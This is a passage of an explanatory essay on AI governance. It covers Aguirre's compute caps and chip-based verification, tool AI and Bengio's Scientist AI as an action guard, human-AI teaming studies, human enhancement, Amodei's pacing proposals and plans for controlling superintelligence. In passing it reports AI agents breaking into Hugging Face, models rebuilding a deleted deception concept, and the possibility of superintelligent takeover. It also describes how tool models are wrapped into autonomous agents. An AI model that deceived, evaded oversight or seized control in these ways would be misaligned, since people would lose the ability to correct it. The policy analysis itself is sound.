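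Removing the features that might make an AI conscious may be very hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* points out that one structure in Claude that resembles a leading theory's account of consciousness also lets Claude reason through several steps, so removing that structure would make Claude much less useful. Models also tend to rebuild a deleted concept somewhere harder to find, so developers can't get rid of deception simply by deleting the concept.

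Critics have compared preventing AI consciousness to lobotomy. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, Hoel answers that it is more like a prophylactic, because today's AI may not be conscious, and if it is, its consciousness is probably not the human kind that would make it a moral patient like us. His answer works best for systems that developers design to be non-conscious from the start. Altering an existing model is harder to defend, since the reason for altering it is that it might already have experiences.

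Neither proposal would make AI less able to take over. A superintelligence with no inner life could still defeat us, and its victory would be worse than a conscious AI's by nearly everyone's standards, because nobody in the civilisation it built would experience anything. Barnett could no longer say that such a future might be as good as ours. Developers who removed an AI's moral claims would therefore have even more reason to ensure they could control it.

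Believers in succession don't base their objection to human primacy mainly on what is good for people. Shiller could grant that every person alive would do better under human primacy and still object, because he rejects the assumption behind premise 3 that only human parties count. In his view, an agreement that benefited every company, government and patient could still be unjust to the beings it kept from existing.

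## What keeping humans the most capable would require

Someone who rejects Shiller's objection still has to show that companies and governments can agree to keep humans the most capable actors and act on that agreement (Premise 4). They would need a rule clear enough for inspectors to spot a violation before the violator had built something nobody could stop. The rule would also have to keep working as algorithms improved, and leave participants enough of the benefits of AI that they didn't want to quit.

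### Aguirre's proposal

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants to prohibit AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and superhumanly intelligent, while allowing systems that lack at least one of the three traits. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but can only play Go. A self-driving car acts by itself but has a narrow job. A very knowledgeable chatbot that only answers questions is general and capable but passive. A system with all three traits could replace a person outright.

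There is no agreed test for generality or autonomy, so a law that relied on those words would be hard to enforce. Aguirre therefore adds limits on computation, which inspectors can count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second to run an AI system. They would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second in use. By his rough conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP a second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The fastest permitted system would therefore need about 100,000 chips, which could also reach the training limit in about 116 days. A company that trained a small model on a larger model's answers would also have to count the computation used to train the larger model.

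The speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second would still allow AI to do a great deal. If a model needs 10¹² operations to write a word (an invented figure), a million copies could each write 100 words a second. Aguirre accepts that a limit on computation probably won't stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He intends the limits mainly to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence.

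Aguirre would use liability and licences to regulate systems below the limits. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product does even if it took reasonable care, as the owner of a tiger does. He would apply this rule to systems with all three properties, make everyone responsible for the product jointly liable, and in some cases hold executives criminally responsible. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Since no company can pay for a catastrophe, he also wants regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone builds them.

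Verifying compliance would depend on the chips. One company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Governments could require each chip to hold a secret key for signing messages, much as a phone does. Inspectors could then locate a chip by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be designed to connect only to approved chips, and to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences. Several governments could share the power to renew licences, so that none could act alone.

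Aguirre would begin with an American pause on training runs above the limit, then add registration and rules for chips. A treaty with China and other chip-making countries would then set up an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, and countries that stayed out would face restrictions on buying advanced chips from members. These measures would give inspectors much better evidence than a satellite photograph of a data centre. But a country with its own chip factories could leave out the security features, so the treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese factories as well as American ones.

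### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

When Aguirre published his proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much computation. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, used about half as much. Developers had been increasing the computation used to train their leading models four- or fivefold a year, so the largest models have probably passed the limit. A government that adopted it now might have to ban models people already use.

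Any fixed limit on computation also becomes weaker over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed fell 2.5-fold each year. He concedes that a limit wouldn't be useful for long if the training efficiency of the most capable systems improved as quickly. For language models, Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed was falling about threefold a year, with a plausible range of roughly twofold to fivefold.

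That estimate predates the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, efficiency would rise about eightfold a year (3 to the power of 1.9). This is a rough guess, since METR measured capabilities and not efficiency. The table shows how much computation would match a model trained at the limit today, and how many H100 chips could supply it in 116 days.

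| Years from now | FLOP needed (threefold gain) | Chips | FLOP needed (eightfold gain) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 12,500 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

A site with 100,000 chips is a vast building with its own power supply, whereas 200 chips fit in 25 ordinary servers. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP in about four years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one. They would then be inspecting universities and medium-sized firms. Aguirre proposed only a reporting requirement at that level.

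A limit on training might slow these gains in efficiency. Researchers test new algorithms by running large experiments, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress in efficiency appears only in large models. But a limit wouldn't stop people, or the AI systems they already have, from working out better methods on paper, so it would probably keep humans the most capable for some years rather than permanently. Aguirre asks for little more than that, since he accepts that people might later choose to build more powerful systems, or even let machines run the world, once they understood what they were doing.

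### Tools instead of agents

An agreement would be easier to keep if its members could still get most of what they wanted from AI. Aguirre thinks they would lose "surprisingly little". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, and biologists worldwide use it. He admits that curing every disease would take longer with such tools, and calls this a real drawback.

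AlphaFold is narrow, though, and drug researchers also need help that draws on many fields. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general tool called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals in the world, so Bengio expects it to have no reason to deceive anyone. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. It could also check the actions other AI systems propose and block any that it estimated were too likely to cause serious harm.

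The guard would have to be extremely accurate. If an AI agent took ten million actions a day, and the guard let through every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, it could still allow up to ten serious accidents a day on average.

A Scientist AI might understand far more than any person and still leave humans the most capable actors, because a tool's abilities count towards its user's. Keeping humans the most capable therefore doesn't strictly require limiting how intelligent AI is, provided that developers can build it without autonomy and people actually make the decisions.

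But people can easily turn a machine that answers questions into an agent. A user asks which action is most likely to achieve her goal, has a simple program carry it out, reports the result and asks again. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published AutoGPT, which put the model in such a loop. AutoGPT worked badly, but companies have since trained models specifically to act as agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted this in 2016, arguing that agents would outcompete tools because they can also decide what to look up, what to calculate and what to try next.

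Aguirre accepts that trying hard to increase any one of his three properties tends to increase the others. He suggests building models that plan poorly, or that avoid questions about what to do. Many customers would dislike both kinds of model. A company that runs a model on its own computers could at least watch for loops like AutoGPT's, but it loses that ability once it publishes the model's files. A rule that allowed only tools would therefore have to restrict what developers may publish, and perhaps what users may do.

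### Whether people still add anything

People using tool AI stay ahead of autonomous AI only while they contribute something themselves. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Working together usually improved results when the person was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

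A person can make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor overrules it on 20 of them, correcting 5 of its 10 mistakes but changing 15 right answers to wrong ones, so together they get 80 right. She helps only if she can tell which answers to distrust, and this becomes harder as the AI makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published before the middle of 2023, and newer results are mixed. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors using GPT-4 managed difficult cases better than doctors without it, but about as well as GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 study of nearly 1,300 British adults, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that language models working alone identified a relevant illness in about 95% of the test cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than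 35%, partly because they left out symptoms, and did no better than people using their usual methods.

Nikolas Zöller and colleagues got a more encouraging result in 2025 from more than 2,000 medical cases. They pooled diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately, and the mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. This suggests that people can add something even when they are less accurate, but the improvement depended on combining the answers with a formula rather than letting a doctor make the final decision.

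These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and all used questions whose answers experts could mark. Judging by METR's and Epoch AI's trials of open-ended work, people seem to contribute more when nobody has defined the task. People may also come to contribute less if using AI makes them less capable. Zvi reports an Anthropic study of 2,000 Claude users, whose sense of their own capability dipped slightly over six months, particularly among young adults. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so the cause is unclear.

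### Changing people instead

Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which aims to connect brains to computers, put its first implant in a person in January 2024. Such implants let paralysed people move a cursor, and some tested by other companies and universities let them speak through a computer. They mostly restore abilities that healthy people already have. A faster connection might do little for healthy people. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in 2024 that people think and act at about ten bits of information a second, although their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the limit is the speed of the brain itself, which a faster connection wouldn't change.

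Genetic selection is slower still. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic scores would raise that figure, but a child born in 2028 might begin a research career only around 2050. Even if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2045, that child would be 17.

The most radical idea is emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a diagram is still a long way from a working emulation. If emulation worked, it could raise human capabilities quickly, because a computer can copy a mind and speed it up. But a billionaire with 10,000 copies of himself would worry other people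 much as an AI does, and it isn't obvious that the copies would count as human.

Embryo selection also requires IVF, which many families can't afford, and implants require brain surgery, so most people would have to wait. An army might enhance its officers before anyone else could refuse enhancement or demand it for themselves. Enhancement can't replace a limit on AI, because the limit would have to last for decades to give people time to catch up.

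### Pacing

Amodei accepts that AI will surpass people, but wants developers to go slowly enough to make it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

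He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 could hardly plan or deceive, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. Today's models show these problems, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, then that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and then that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

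In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined on 30 November what American law should require. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Officials or approved auditors would test the models, and regulators could block training or release if a model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities. After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

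The waiting period limits speed most directly. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short, and assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei wants. But researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited, so the real delay would be shorter.

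Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too few. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

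Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he objects only because a pause is infeasible, he may share the interest that premise 3 describes and doubt premise 4. If he thinks a pause would be undesirable even with every country taking part, he doesn't share that interest. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say which he believes.

A pause could also depend on evidence of danger instead of a fixed schedule. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop some of its work and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. This would delay harmless models less than a scheduled pause, but it works only if the tests detect dangerous capabilities.

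Regulators would need a way to measure how fast AI was improving. OpenAI would apply its perplexity measure to base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into useful agents. A company could make its agents much more capable through that further training without changing the perplexity score. According to Zvi, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of the work of building AI they have automated. That comes closer to measuring the danger Amodei describes. But a company has a reason to keep its score low on any measure that could slow it down. Zvi worries that companies could also game risk reports, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California law alongside the one it actually uses.

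### Plans for keeping control

Slowing down helps only if developers know what to do with a superintelligence when they build one. Zvi knows of no plan for controlling one that would be both stable and better than a handover.

If people kept a veto over important decisions, a company or country that dropped its veto could act faster, so the arrangement would last only if somebody stopped anyone from doing so. The enforcer would need superintelligence too. If a few people commanded the enforcer, they could rule everyone else, and if it decided for itself, people would have handed over power after all. Zvi adds that saying "handover is not the plan" doesn't provide a plan. He thinks it would be rather insane to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for what happens even if it is aligned.

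Boaz Barak's more hopeful plan, as Zvi describes it, relies on trustworthy AI to contain the rest. Whether this works depends partly on how long it takes to check a new system. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers need nine months to decide that a system is trustworthy, and careless developers are six months behind them. The careless developers' newest systems would be three months more advanced than anything people can trust. If checking took only three months, the trustworthy systems would be three months ahead. Each month behind also matters more when progress is faster, which is one reason for the cap on progress that Barak wants.

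Barak's plan would need inspectors much like those in Aguirre's, to find developers who exceeded the permitted speed. If governments could enforce a speed limit, they could probably enforce a ceiling too. Their choice between the two plans would then depend more on how far they trusted AI to guard them than on which plan was easier to enforce.

### What restraint would cost

Delay would most harm people who are already old or ill, and any limit on AI would lose their support unless it left room for medical tools. A limit would also give whoever enforces it a great deal of power. Aguirre admits that, within one country, his system looks a lot like nationalizing computation. An official who can stop a dangerous experiment by refusing to renew a chip's licence can also shut down the computers of a hospital or an opposition newspaper. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each shutdown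 would reduce that danger but slow the response to a real emergency.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international body could let foreign governments restrict what American AI may say. A treaty could avoid this by letting inspectors see how much computation a company used but not its data or models, as Aguirre suggests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would protect established companies because new ones couldn't afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of them. Rules that applied only above a high computation threshold would exempt most start-ups, but lowering the threshold would exempt fewer of them.

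Defectors are a harder problem, because a country that secretly continued might gain a lead, and threatening to sabotage its data centres could lead to war. A country could also avoid any limit on training by stealing models instead. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the Chinese government may well be stealing American companies' models already. But a country that relies on theft can't get far ahead of its victims, so an American slowdown would partly slow China too, at least until China's own developers caught up.

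China also has to believe that a limit isn't aimed at it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's first pacing essay as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made that charge easier to believe. The restrictions preserve the American lead that makes a slowdown seem acceptable in Washington, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust a proposed limit.

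Even a purely American law is unlikely to pass. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responds to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, and that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin expects more success with narrower measures, such as requiring companies to secure their models against theft before they train more powerful ones.
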